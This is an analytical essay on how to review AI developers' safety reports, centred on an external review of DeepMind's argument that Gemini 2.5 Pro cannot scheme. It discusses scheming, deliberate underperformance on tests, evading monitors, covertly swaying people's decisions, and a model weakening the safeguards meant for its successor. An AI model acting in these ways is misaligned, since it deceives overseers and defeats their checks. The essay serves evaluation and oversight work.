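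The second case concerns a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio had not published its recommendation when OpenAI released its report, so OpenAI did not ignore it. But OpenAI did not explain how its choice of format might affect the result, and a reader could easily have attributed the equal scores to the models rather than to the test.

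The Claude 4 report described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example. Readers could not tell whether the questions required simple facts or planning and reasoning, so they did not know what a high score meant.

The three researchers who scored the reports also helped write the standard, and they accept that others could reasonably score some items differently. Their sample came from companies already at the forefront of reporting. Some other companies had published no report on their main model, or too little to score. The scores describe practice in spring 2025, and nobody appears to have published a similar STREAM assessment of the 2026 system cards. Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was becoming more detailed over time.

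### Claims without enough support

STREAM assesses how a developer reports each test. *From Claims to Compliance* (Mahule, 2026) instead graded 412 individual claims about safety, evaluation and alignment, taken from 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 reports by HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford University. The study used a three-point scale aligned with the policy work of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

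| | Well supported | Middle grade | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 412 claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

The middle grade is the largest, so the result depends heavily on how a reader counts it. A strict reader could say that 62% of claims fall short, and a lenient one could say that 80% have at least some support. Either way, safety claims do worse than claims in general.

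The scale measures whether readers can verify a claim, so an unsubstantiated claim may still be correct, and even a well-supported one may rest on a poor test. The boundaries between grades are also a matter of judgement. Reed and colleagues had detailed written rules for each criterion but still needed meetings, and occasionally a vote, to agree on scores.

Mahule estimates that 33.5% to 42.8% of claims are well supported, a range calculated by repeatedly resampling the data. A standard formula gives almost exactly the same range for 412 unrelated claims. But the claims came from only 92 documents, about 4.5 from each, and claims in the same card are probably similarly well supported, so the real uncertainty is likely to be greater. The sample also combines developers' cards with HELM's reports, which come from outside testers, so the percentages do not describe developers alone. They may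 not apply to the long system cards of the largest companies, which differ greatly from a typical Hugging Face card.

### Scorecards for whole companies

Several organisations grade whole companies and use safety documents as part of their evidence. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, is the closest to a completeness check. It scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about topics such as training data, computing power and how people use their models. The average score was 40 out of 100 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024, though the indicators changed between the two. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how mature companies' risk management is, relying heavily on their safety frameworks. No company scored above 35% in its July 2025 ratings.

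The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has a wider scope. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six categories, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The categories were risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The panel used public material and the companies' survey answers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first with a C+ and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

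None of the three failing companies answered the survey, and neither did Alibaba. Their grades therefore reflect some mixture of what they do and what they tell outsiders, and a reader cannot separate the two. The previous edition had the same problem, since only five of eight companies answered its survey (Fortune, 2025). The panel may still be justified in marking down a company that does not respond, because the company could have corrected any mistake by answering.

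Mistral objected that the framework did not suit its approach of releasing models for anyone to download and modify. The objection is partly valid, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that other people run on their own computers. But this lack of control also makes a full report before release more important. McCaslin and colleagues point out that the decision to release such a model is often irreversible.

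A scorecard usually takes a document's contents as given. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because OpenAI ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. The ranking shows that OpenAI reported more testing, but not whether the tests were good or whether the results supported a particular release. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. An external reviewer can use a scorecard to find missing documents, but should not count its grade as separate evidence for claims that the graders took from the developer's own documents.

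### When a complete report makes a bad argument

A developer can earn full marks under several STREAM criteria by admitting to poor practice. Suppose a developer reports that it tested the model under only one set of conditions because it ran out of time, that its safety team had six hours to consider the results, and that half the team objected but the chief executive heard them out and overruled them. Each statement could receive full credit because STREAM requires only disclosure and explanation, yet the case for releasing the model would still be very weak. McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard does not measure the quality of the tests or of the conclusions drawn from them.

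Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluation Cards* that developers may use a high completeness score as proof of good testing. The paper calls this "safetywashing". Their public tool, also called Evaluation Cards, combines test records from many sources and shows what is missing. To discourage safetywashing, it gives no letter grades and sets no pass mark, but Reuel and colleagues admit that they cannot fully prevent it.

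A low completeness score in their figures may mean only that another automated tool has not yet generated a card for that benchmark. The median benchmark in their collection has only 10.7% of the documentation they look for, but much of that documentation comes from these cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks used on OpenAI's GPT-5, those with a matching card scored 93% for completeness and the others 11%.

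Completeness is still worth scoring because some omissions make disagreements impossible to settle. Three organisations reported scores from 84.7% to 98.9% for GPT-5 on the same mathematics test. Readers cannot understand the difference without knowing how each organisation ran the test, yet 96.5% of the results in the collection lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat them. In 180 cases where a developer and an outsider had both tested the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders reported 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers reported none.

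Scoring also makes it harder for a developer to excuse an omission. If one company publishes expert scores for a biology test, a competitor that leaves them out cannot easily claim that publishing them is impossible or unsafe. If a developer states in advance which results would change its mind, future reviewers can hold it to that statement.

The total score matters less than which items are missing. A report that satisfied every applicable STREAM criterion except the one on elicitation techniques would score at least 95%. If the developer's main claim is that the model cannot help someone make a biological weapon, that gap could leave readers unable to tell whether the model lacks the ability or the testers did not try hard enough. The reviewer should therefore identify the claims that the document's conclusions depend on and report the omissions that affect them first.

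## Testing the argument

Once a reviewer has found the claims that a document's conclusion depends on, the next step is to check whether those claims are well founded and whether the conclusion follows from them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* does this for a published argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. A team from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI and City St George's, University of London, published the review in April 2026. Six people each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four months of full-time work for one person.

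Mary Phuong and eight co-authors published the safety case for Google DeepMind in May 2025. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing unintended goals) because it lacked abilities it would need. An inability argument like this doesn't require proving what a model's goals are, which is harder. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and for being unusually explicit about its reasoning and some of its weaknesses.

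### Claims, arguments and evidence

The reviewers used a notation called claims, arguments, evidence (CAE), which sets out a safety case as a tree. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a test result, a record or some other observation. An argument explains why a piece of evidence, or a group of smaller claims, establishes the claim above it.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed stricter rules for building these trees. Each step should be deductive wherever possible, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the higher one must be true. Suppose a developer claims that its testing was sound because the procedure was right, the software that marked the answers worked, and the tested model was the released one. Those three claims guarantee the conclusion only if nothing else could have spoiled the tests. The developer therefore needs a "side claim"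 that nothing else could have, supported by its own evidence.

Evidence must also help to distinguish a claim from its opposite, which is what the likelihood ratio measures. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of marking software that performed well on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, the old results don't show how the software handles the new ones.

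The third rule is to search for defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds. Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot help with cyberattacks because it scored only 10% on a test:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as an outsider's demonstration that the model can help.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as the discovery that the testers used an older version of the model.
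- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but attacks the step to the conclusion, for example because the test does not resemble real attacks.

Under Assurance 2.0, a safety case is finished only when its authors have answered every defeater they found or consciously accepted the doubt that remains.

Small doubts add up quickly in a large argument tree. If every step is deductive and the claims at the bottom are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each bottom claim. Twenty bottom claims that are each 95% certain give about 36% confidence in the top claim (0.95^20). Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer ratings of low, medium and high to numerical probabilities, partly because an earlier study of 12 numerical methods found that each could give implausible results.

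Robin Bloomfield also co-wrote the review, so its favourable assessment of Assurance 2.0 is not an independent test of the method. Readers can still judge the review's criticisms of DeepMind for themselves.

### Fixing the claim, the harm and the system

The reviewers first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they would not influence each other's first impressions. They then tried to work out what decision the document was meant to support, but could not.

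The reviewers also found that the claim at the top of DeepMind's diagram, that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, was too broad for the text beneath it. There, DeepMind argued only that the model could not cause such harm by scheming. Taken literally, the claim also covers harm the model causes by mistake. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, because it assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whatever the model's goals were. In that case, the claim depends heavily on oversight, which the tests did not measure. The reviewers recommended either narrowing the claim or adding arguments about the other ways a model could cause harm.

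DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it themselves as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They based this definition on New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale. In another 2025 paper, DeepMind had described severe harm as consequential enough to "significantly harm humanity", which suggests a much higher threshold.

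Next, the reviewers asked what the "model" in the claim included. They drew a diagram of a typical internal system with 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who set tasks or step in. DeepMind mainly tested one of these, the language model itself. The other components can change what the system can do. For example, instructions or stored notes might give the model information about its situation that it could not have worked out alone.

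DeepMind limited its conclusion to Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors within four months. The reviewers wanted it to state which observations would invalidate the argument sooner, because developers are actively improving some of the abilities that could undermine it. Planning and understanding other people's thinking, for example, make a model more useful but could also help it scheme. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro could solve three of the eleven situational awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges. The newsletter writer thezvi noted in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google reported further gains on machine learning research and misalignment for the next model but gave no details. Without the scores, outsiders cannot tell whether an inability argument still holds.

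### Listing the routes to harm

DeepMind's paper considered three threats: a model might sabotage code, research or people's decisions. To catch any that DeepMind had missed, the reviewers made their own list of routes to severe harm and compared it with DeepMind's. They had already read the paper, so their list was not fully independent, but it went well beyond those three threats.

| Route to harm | Must the model be misaligned? | Abilities needed, according to the reviewers | Their view of its plausibility |
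|---|---|---|---|
| A model weakens the safety systems that will later guard a more capable successor | Yes | Probably situational awareness; generally not stealth | Low to moderate, and rising |
| Staff rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand or control their own systems | No | Only the ability to act on its own | High without strong oversight |
| A model causes severe harm directly | Yes | Coding ability; the surrounding system may partly supply awareness and stealth | Low to medium-high, depending on the target |
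| An employee's mistake gives a model too much access | No | Awareness and stealth help but are not essential | Moderate without further safeguards |

The reviewers rated plausibility by their own judgment, without data on how often such events happen. The two routes that do not require a misaligned model show that DeepMind's top claim is too broad, but they do not affect its narrower argument about scheming. The other two challenge that narrower argument, because they involve a misaligned model that may need less stealth than DeepMind assumed. In the first route, for example, the reviewers thought that AI could produce more work than people could reliably check.

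### DeepMind's argument as a tree

Stealth here means the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's understanding of what it is and how people are using it, together with the ability to act on that understanding. In simplified form, DeepMind's argument looks like this:

- **Top claim:** The model could not cause severe harm, even if misaligned.
  - **1.** To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
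    - **1a.** It would need top human-level stealth, because ordinary oversight stops almost all humans, AI gets oversight at least as close, and AI resembles humans in the ways that matter.
    - **1b.** It would need basic situational awareness, according to expert consensus.
  - **2.** The model lacks at least one of these abilities.
    - **2a.** It lacks top human-level stealth, because it does worse than humans on a set of five tests.
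    - **2b.** It lacks basic situational awareness, because it fails on a set of eleven tests.

Let *H* mean that the model could cause severe harm, *S* that it has enough stealth and *A* that it has enough situational awareness. Claim 1 is that *H* implies both *S* and *A*. Claim 2 is that at least one of *S* and *A* is false. Together they imply that *H* is false, so the top step is valid. If the conclusion is wrong, claim 1 or claim 2 must be false.

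The reviewers objected to the "at least one" in claim 2 because they thought a model with only one of the abilities might still cause severe harm. Suppose that claims 2a and 2b each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong. If severe harm requires both abilities, the model is dangerous only if both claims are wrong, which has a 4% chance. If either ability is enough, the model is dangerous if either claim is wrong, and the chance rises to 36%. DeepMind's second set of tests therefore provides a backup only if claim 1 is true. These figures are invented, and in practice one flaw in the testing could make both claims wrong.

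### Whether severe harm needs exceptional stealth

DeepMind supported claim 1a by comparing a model with an employee. It argued that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. DeepMind labelled this evidence "threat modelling and examples" in its diagram, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph in the paper, with no worked examples or data, and called it an intuitive analogy.

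They then looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused great harm. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, the normal checks failed to stop a faulty change from reaching a powerful system, and no exceptional stealth was required.

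Whether these cases refute DeepMind's premise depends partly on its wording. In the diagram, the premise is that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm", with no mention of intent. CrowdStrike is a counterexample if severe harm starts at $1 billion, as the reviewers proposed. Knight Capital's loss was less than half that amount, so it is not a counterexample. If severe harm means significant harm to humanity, even CrowdStrike may not qualify.

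But the argument about scheming only needs a premise about people who intend harm, which an accident cannot directly refute. Someone who wanted to cause the CrowdStrike outage would have had to find a suitable fault, expect the checks to miss it and accept the risk of getting caught. Fear of punishment deters many saboteurs but does not prevent honest mistakes, so accidents do not test how well oversight deters sabotage.

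Accidents are still relevant because the checks on a software update examine the update, not its author's motives. If a disastrous change can pass them by accident, a saboteur could get a similar one through deliberately. A saboteur can also look for the most damaging fault available, while most accidental faults do little harm. Sabotage would take technical skill and access, but perhaps not much stealth if the damage was done within minutes. The two cases weaken DeepMind's premise, but they do not show how much stealth a model would need.

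A case of deliberate concealment would be better evidence. The reviewers mention one, at the French bank Société Générale, but only in an appendix and without details. In 2008 the bank announced a loss of about €4.9 billion from unauthorised bets by a trader, Jérôme Kerviel. He did not intend the loss, but he deliberately hid the bets from the bank's controls and succeeded for a long time in a closely regulated business. DeepMind could answer that Kerviel was one of the few highly skilled people whom its premise already excludes. It would then need to measure people's skill at stealth by something other than whether they succeeded, because otherwise no case could count against the premise.

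Google later narrowed the premise. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google wrote that a model would need both abilities to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. This wording no longer covers accidents or every route to harm. But the report cites the May 2025 paper for support, so it does not fill the gap in the evidence about oversight.

Claim 1b has a similar weakness. To show expert consensus, DeepMind cited a 2022 essay by Ajeya Cotra and a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues. The reviewers found that Cotra's essay supports the idea that a scheming model needs some situational awareness, but does not establish how much. Ngo and colleagues also describe ways for AI to go wrong that require no situational awareness.

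### Twenty defeaters, half of them DeepMind's own

Two reviewers each took one branch of the tree, looked for defeaters at every step and then criticised each other's work. Their published list contains 20 defeaters, 10 of them marked as already noted by DeepMind.

| Part of the argument | DeepMind's own caveats | What the reviewers added |
|---|---|---|
| The need for top human-level stealth | AI may act faster than humans, have more opportunities to cause harm, or have superhuman skills that people cannot follow | The system around the model may partly supply stealth and awareness |
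| The strength of oversight | Companies may oversee AI less closely than staff, to save money or because it writes so much code | No evidence from practice on how well human reviewers and monitors perform |
| The stealth tests | The tests may be too hard or too specific; the human comparison scores are few and noisy | The tests mainly cover the model alone, not the system in use |
| The situational awareness tests | The tests may be too hard or too specific | Most of the tests are alike, and the pass mark is arbitrary |
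| Both sets of tests | Low scores may reflect poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance | DeepMind offers no argument for ruling this out |

DeepMind considered its caveats important but still expected the safety case to hold in the near future. Assurance 2.0 allows a developer to accept a remaining doubt if it explains the decision. The reviewers found no estimate of the remaining risks and no explanation of why they were acceptable, so they judged the case incomplete. Readers can check this criticism against DeepMind's paper without having to judge how dangerous Gemini was.

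A count of defeaters is a poor measure of a safety case. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which a case with 15 of its 20 defeaters resolved scores 15|20. The score would be the same whether the other five were trivial or one of them was fatal. A reviewer could also lower it by splitting one doubt into several. Assurance 2.0 sets no general pass mark. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applied the method to a safety case about cyber misuse, concludes that practitioners must propose their own thresholds for each system and decision.

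The reviewers may also have contributed more than the notation. Many of the main concerns had occurred to at least one reviewer during the first, unstructured reading, and reviewers with more experience of AI and safety engineering spotted more of them. The tree helped by tying each doubt to a particular step, so that DeepMind could see what it needed to answer. But the detailed analysis left out some good points from the first reading, such as the point that a model needs no stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.

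### What the test results support

The reviewers rated how strongly the test results supported each claim, on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They did not publish numbers, because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters in practice | Moderate | Weak |
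| The model did poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in practice | Weak | Weak |

The results support narrow claims about the tests better than broad claims about deployment. Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the useful evidence because they came closest to measuring covert action directly. A third required long-term strategy, so a stealthy model could still fail it through poor planning. The remaining two measured abilities such as persuasion as much as stealth. The reviewers treat these two inconsistently, as almost uninformative in one appendix and as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim in another.

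The reviewers counted only about three distinct tests among the eleven for situational awareness, because nine of them required the model to notice that a setting prevented it from finishing its task. If a model with situational awareness failed each distinct kind of test half the time, it would fail all of eleven independent tests 0.05% of the time (0.5^11), but all of three independent tests 12.5% of the time (0.5^3).

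The reviewers' ratings are judgements too, and another team might rate the same evidence differently. But the reviewers gave a reason for each rating, so DeepMind or anyone else can dispute any particular rating.

### Three counter-cases

A counter-case is a structured argument against a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving this task to a separate team, which may think of objections that the original authors would not. A single strong objection can be enough to defeat a safety case, while its authors have to deal with every serious one. The reviewers built three counter-cases against parts of the safety case that DeepMind's conclusion depends on. They tried to show only that DeepMind had not justified that conclusion, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

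The first counter-case consists of six arguments against the use of test results, any one of which would be sufficient if strong enough. The arguments are that the model may have underperformed on purpose; that the situational awareness tests are too narrow; that the stealth evidence is weaker than it looks; that the tests record what a model did rather than what it was able to do; that DeepMind never explains why tests of this kind are enough; and that testing from the outside cannot provide the confidence that a potentially catastrophic system needs.

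Safety engineers often require a failure probability of around one in a billion for such systems. A system that fails with probability *p* in each trial has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of passing *n* trials without a failure. That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, so testers would need about three billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a system meets the one-in-a-billion requirement, even if every trial is realistic.

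This sixth argument would rule out any safety case based on outside testing alone, however good the tests. The reviewers also accept that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field. Their criticism of the nine similar tests is more useful because DeepMind could respond by designing different ones.

The second counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind's paper does not specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can step in or who can shut the model down. The reviewers add that people get tired, trust machines too much and may not keep up with the volume of AI work. They also cite DeepMind's own result that models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. If AI systems help write the software that monitors AI, oversight is no longer independent of the models it is meant to control.

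The third counter-case is that no test can justify deployment by itself. A developer also needs to control changes to the model after testing, protect the testing software from interference, give someone the authority to stop a release, and employ competent safety staff who can report problems without being blamed. If any of these safeguards is missing, good test results could be misleading. For example, results for one version of a model may not apply to the next update.

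The reviewers drew detailed diagrams for two of the counter-cases but left them out of the paper to save space. Readers therefore cannot check these arguments step by step the way the reviewers checked DeepMind's.

### Research paper or deployment decision

The reviewers held DeepMind's paper to the standard for a safety case that supports a decision to deploy a model, though they did not know whether DeepMind had used it that way. The safety case came out in May 2025, after Gemini 2.5 Pro had launched in late March (Fortune, 2025). But the model card cites the safety case, which suggests that it had some role in DeepMind's safety assessment.

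Other documents suggest that it was exploratory research. In September 2025, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* described its capability levels for misalignment as "exploratory and intended for illustration only". Two months later, the Gemini 3 Pro report stated that the stealth and situational awareness tests had no explicit rules for accepting risk. The field was also young. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research on alignment safety cases by governments, companies and independent groups, and reports that none of the work it cites had been formally peer reviewed.

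A research paper need not meet every requirement of a deployment decision. It can reasonably leave out a full list of hazards, a numerical risk target or proof that the company has a good safety culture, so the third counter-case has little force against it. But researchers should still claim no more than their evidence supports. The criticisms of the broad top claim, the thin evidence about oversight and the nine similar tests are fair whatever DeepMind intended.

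Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, ten days before the date on the review, introduced "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that may arise below its critical levels. One tracked level covers stealth and situational awareness. Google considers a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches no tracked or critical level. Before Google releases a model that reaches the stealth and situational awareness level, or uses it internally in high-risk ways, it must judge either that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough or that the model is very unlikely to have the dangerous tendencies. Google requires a safety case only at the critical levels.

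An assessment that a model has too little stealth and situational awareness to be dangerous can therefore help clear it for release. When an assessment is used this way, the stricter standard is appropriate, and Google needs good evidence for the ability level it sets as the threshold. The review covers only the September 2025 framework, so it does not assess the new rules.

The published review contains no response from DeepMind. The reviewers recommend an exchange in several rounds. With quicker access to DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information, instead of taking weeks to reconstruct the system and its risks. They also recommend that any safety case used to justify deployment list the company as its author, rather than individual employees, because the company is responsible for the release. Readers could then distinguish a company's formal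 case for deployment from its researchers' work in progress.

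## Testing whether evaluation results support the claims

A developer can run a test correctly, report it fully and still draw a conclusion the result does not support. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found that several of its tests supported narrow claims much better than broad ones. A reviewer can ask five questions about any result. Does the test measure the ability named in the claim? Did the testers get the model's best performance? Did the developer set its threshold before it saw the score? Which human or model scores is the result compared with? Would the result hold in real use?

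Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has passages relevant to all five. Both names refer to one model, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026 with strict safeguards for the public (Fable) and looser ones for vetted users (Mythos). Anthropic's framework sets two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but concluded that it had not reached CB-2.

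### From a score to a claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) adapts ideas from psychometrics, the science of testing people's abilities. It defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score. The same score can support one claim and not another, so a test is not valid or invalid in itself. For example, doing well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, is reasonable evidence that a model can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is poor evidence that the model reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, which also takes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking.

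The framework separates a criterion, which testers can measure directly (such as accuracy on a given set of questions), from a construct, which they cannot (such as "mathematical reasoning"). *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reduces the method to asking what the developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. The wider the gap between the claim and the test, the more evidence the developer needs.

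CB-2 is a construct. Nobody can directly measure whether a model would replace a leading weapons scientist, so Anthropic has to infer it from shorter and safer tasks that are very different from that scientist's work. Salaudeen and colleagues consider five forms of validity, and each raises a question about such an inference.

| Form of validity | General question | Question about a claim that a model cannot replace rare experts |
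|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Do the tests cover every stage of the work, or only the stages that are easy to score? |
| Criterion | Do scores agree with, or predict, a trusted measure? | Do people and models with high scores also do better on real research projects? |
| Construct | Does the test measure the intended ability and nothing else? | Could a capable model fail because it refused, ran out of time or misread the instructions? |
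| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Would it hold for a team with months to work and its own software? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the result? | Would a low score lead the developer to relax its safeguards? |

A test that fails to support a broad claim may still support a narrower one, and Salaudeen and colleagues warn against discarding such tests. Reviewers can often apply this advice to a safety document by naming the strongest claim its evidence supports.

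### What the test measures

Anthropic plans to retire one of the automated biology tests in the system card because it is "increasingly concerned" that the results are not meaningful proxies for success in a laboratory. The automatic scoring may reject some approaches that would work and accept some that would not. Mythos 5.1 met all the scoring criteria in only one case out of ten. Without Anthropic's warning, a reader could find that low score reassuring, when it might partly reflect errors in the scoring.

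Anthropic deserves credit for the warning, and it relied little on the result in its conclusion. When a developer gives no such warning, a reviewer should check for the same problem by asking to see some of the answers that failed. If experts think a large share of those answers would have worked, the score underestimates the model's ability.

### Whether the testers got the best performance

Models trained to refuse dangerous requests will fail many dangerous-capability tests even when they have the ability to pass. Anthropic therefore ran its human-led exercises mostly on an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse. It also ran some of its automated tests on this version.

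The substitution removed one source of underperformance but may have added another. The helpful-only version still occasionally refused or did worse than it could. Anthropic also suspects that some of the weaknesses its experts noticed, such as poor scientific judgement, are worse in that version than in the released model. It says similar weaknesses are easy to see in the released model, but concedes that the difference modestly lowers its confidence. A reviewer could ask for a direct comparison in which the same experts grade both versions on harmless research tasks of similar difficulty, without knowing which version they are grading.

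Elicitation also depends on how hard the testers try. When Anthropic tested whether the model could carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing, it used an automated search to find the instructions with the highest success rate. In one of those tests, the search markedly raised the scores of all models but one. A reviewer could reasonably ask whether the biology testers made a comparable effort, since Anthropic reports that better instructions and supporting software partly remedied the weaknesses those testers found.

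The most useful evidence here is a series of scores measured with increasing amounts of time and computing power. If the scores level off, more resources of the same kind would probably not change the result. If they are still rising at the largest amount tested, the developer stopped testing before finding the limit of what the model can do.

### Whether the threshold came first

A developer that interprets a score only after seeing it can nearly always find a reassuring interpretation. STREAM, the reporting standard for biology tests, therefore calls for developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion.

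For each automated biology test, Anthropic published a "benchmark of notable capability". On two long virology tasks the benchmark was a score above 0.80, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On another test, Anthropic had found new scoring methods that better separated recent models. It reported the new scores but kept applying its benchmarks to the old scores. This is good practice because it prevents a developer from choosing whichever measure gives the better result.

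The model also passed benchmarks on both of the automated tests related to CB-2. This did not change the conclusion, because Anthropic regards the abilities these tests measure as necessary but not sufficient for CB-2. That position is defensible, but it means the decision depended on the exercises with human experts, for which the card gives a scoring scale but no score that would have meant CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi made a similar complaint about the card for the next version in November, asking what higher number would have triggered the threshold, though he agreed with Anthropic's decision.

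A reviewer should also check whether the developer holds good and bad results to the same standard. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for recent models and used simulated people. Both reasons are sound, but Anthropic knew about the simulated people before it ran the test, so a reviewer should ask whether it would also have called a low score inconclusive.

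### What the score means beside others

Human scores help readers interpret a model's score. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of virology problems, more than twice the expert average of 0.221, but its score looks mediocre without that comparison. On an automated biological design test, Anthropic compared the model with 57 people from the top of the American job market in that field. A third test has no human scores, and Anthropic compared the model with a public software tool. Beating a tool shows progress, but it doesn't show how the model compares with an expert.

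Comparisons between models can be fragile. Anthropic had recently updated the software for the virology test, and the update reversed the order of two models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 under the old software, but Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 under the new software. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and it is probably right. But then a gap of that size is not good evidence for a developer's claim that a model is no more dangerous than the last one.

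*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on how researchers compare the success rates of attacks on AI models, argues that a valid comparison depends on whether each measurement captures the same underlying ability. Running the same procedure on two systems is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. For example, the same time limit may be ample for one model but far too short for another.

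### Whether the result holds in real use

Anthropic acknowledges that its short automated tests may miss the risk from general improvements that make biological research more productive, and may not reflect how people use models in real research. The tests could underestimate what a real team would achieve, because a team has months to work and can try many approaches. They could also overestimate it, because laboratory work fails in ways that a computer test leaves out. Reviewers checking a claim that a model lacks an ability should focus on possible underestimates, since only those could make the claim false.

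The system that people use may also differ from the model that was tested. When a filter blocks a conversation with Fable 5.1, an older model can take over. Anthropic reran part of its behaviour tests with these filters on and found that the handover made several results slightly worse, because the older models behave a little less well. It also found that the safety instructions on its public website improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Customers who build their own products on the model may not use those instructions, so the improvement may not apply to their products.

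### Why inability is harder to show

One credible demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something, but a failed attempt could mean that the model lacked the ability, refused, ran out of time, received poor instructions or failed on purpose. To show that the model lacks the ability, the developer has to rule out the other explanations. A developer can avoid having to do this by assuming the model has the ability, as Anthropic did when it treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 although it found this hard to determine with full confidence.

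Statistics put a limit on what a run of clean results can show. A system with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of passing *n* independent trials. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a test of 100 trials produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is 2.95%, or about 3%. If the true rate were higher, 100 trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For a large number of trials *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*.

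| Trials with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million similar uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 632,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 750 |

The limit is the highest failure rate that a critic can still suppose after seeing the result, not an estimate of the actual rate, which may be zero. For a widely used product, even a small rate can mean many failures.

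The trials must also be independent. If a tester runs ten questions ten times each, and the model behaves the same way every time it sees a given question, the 100 trials provide only as much evidence as ten, and the upper limit is 26%. Reviewers should therefore ask how many distinct situations a test covered as well as how many times it ran.

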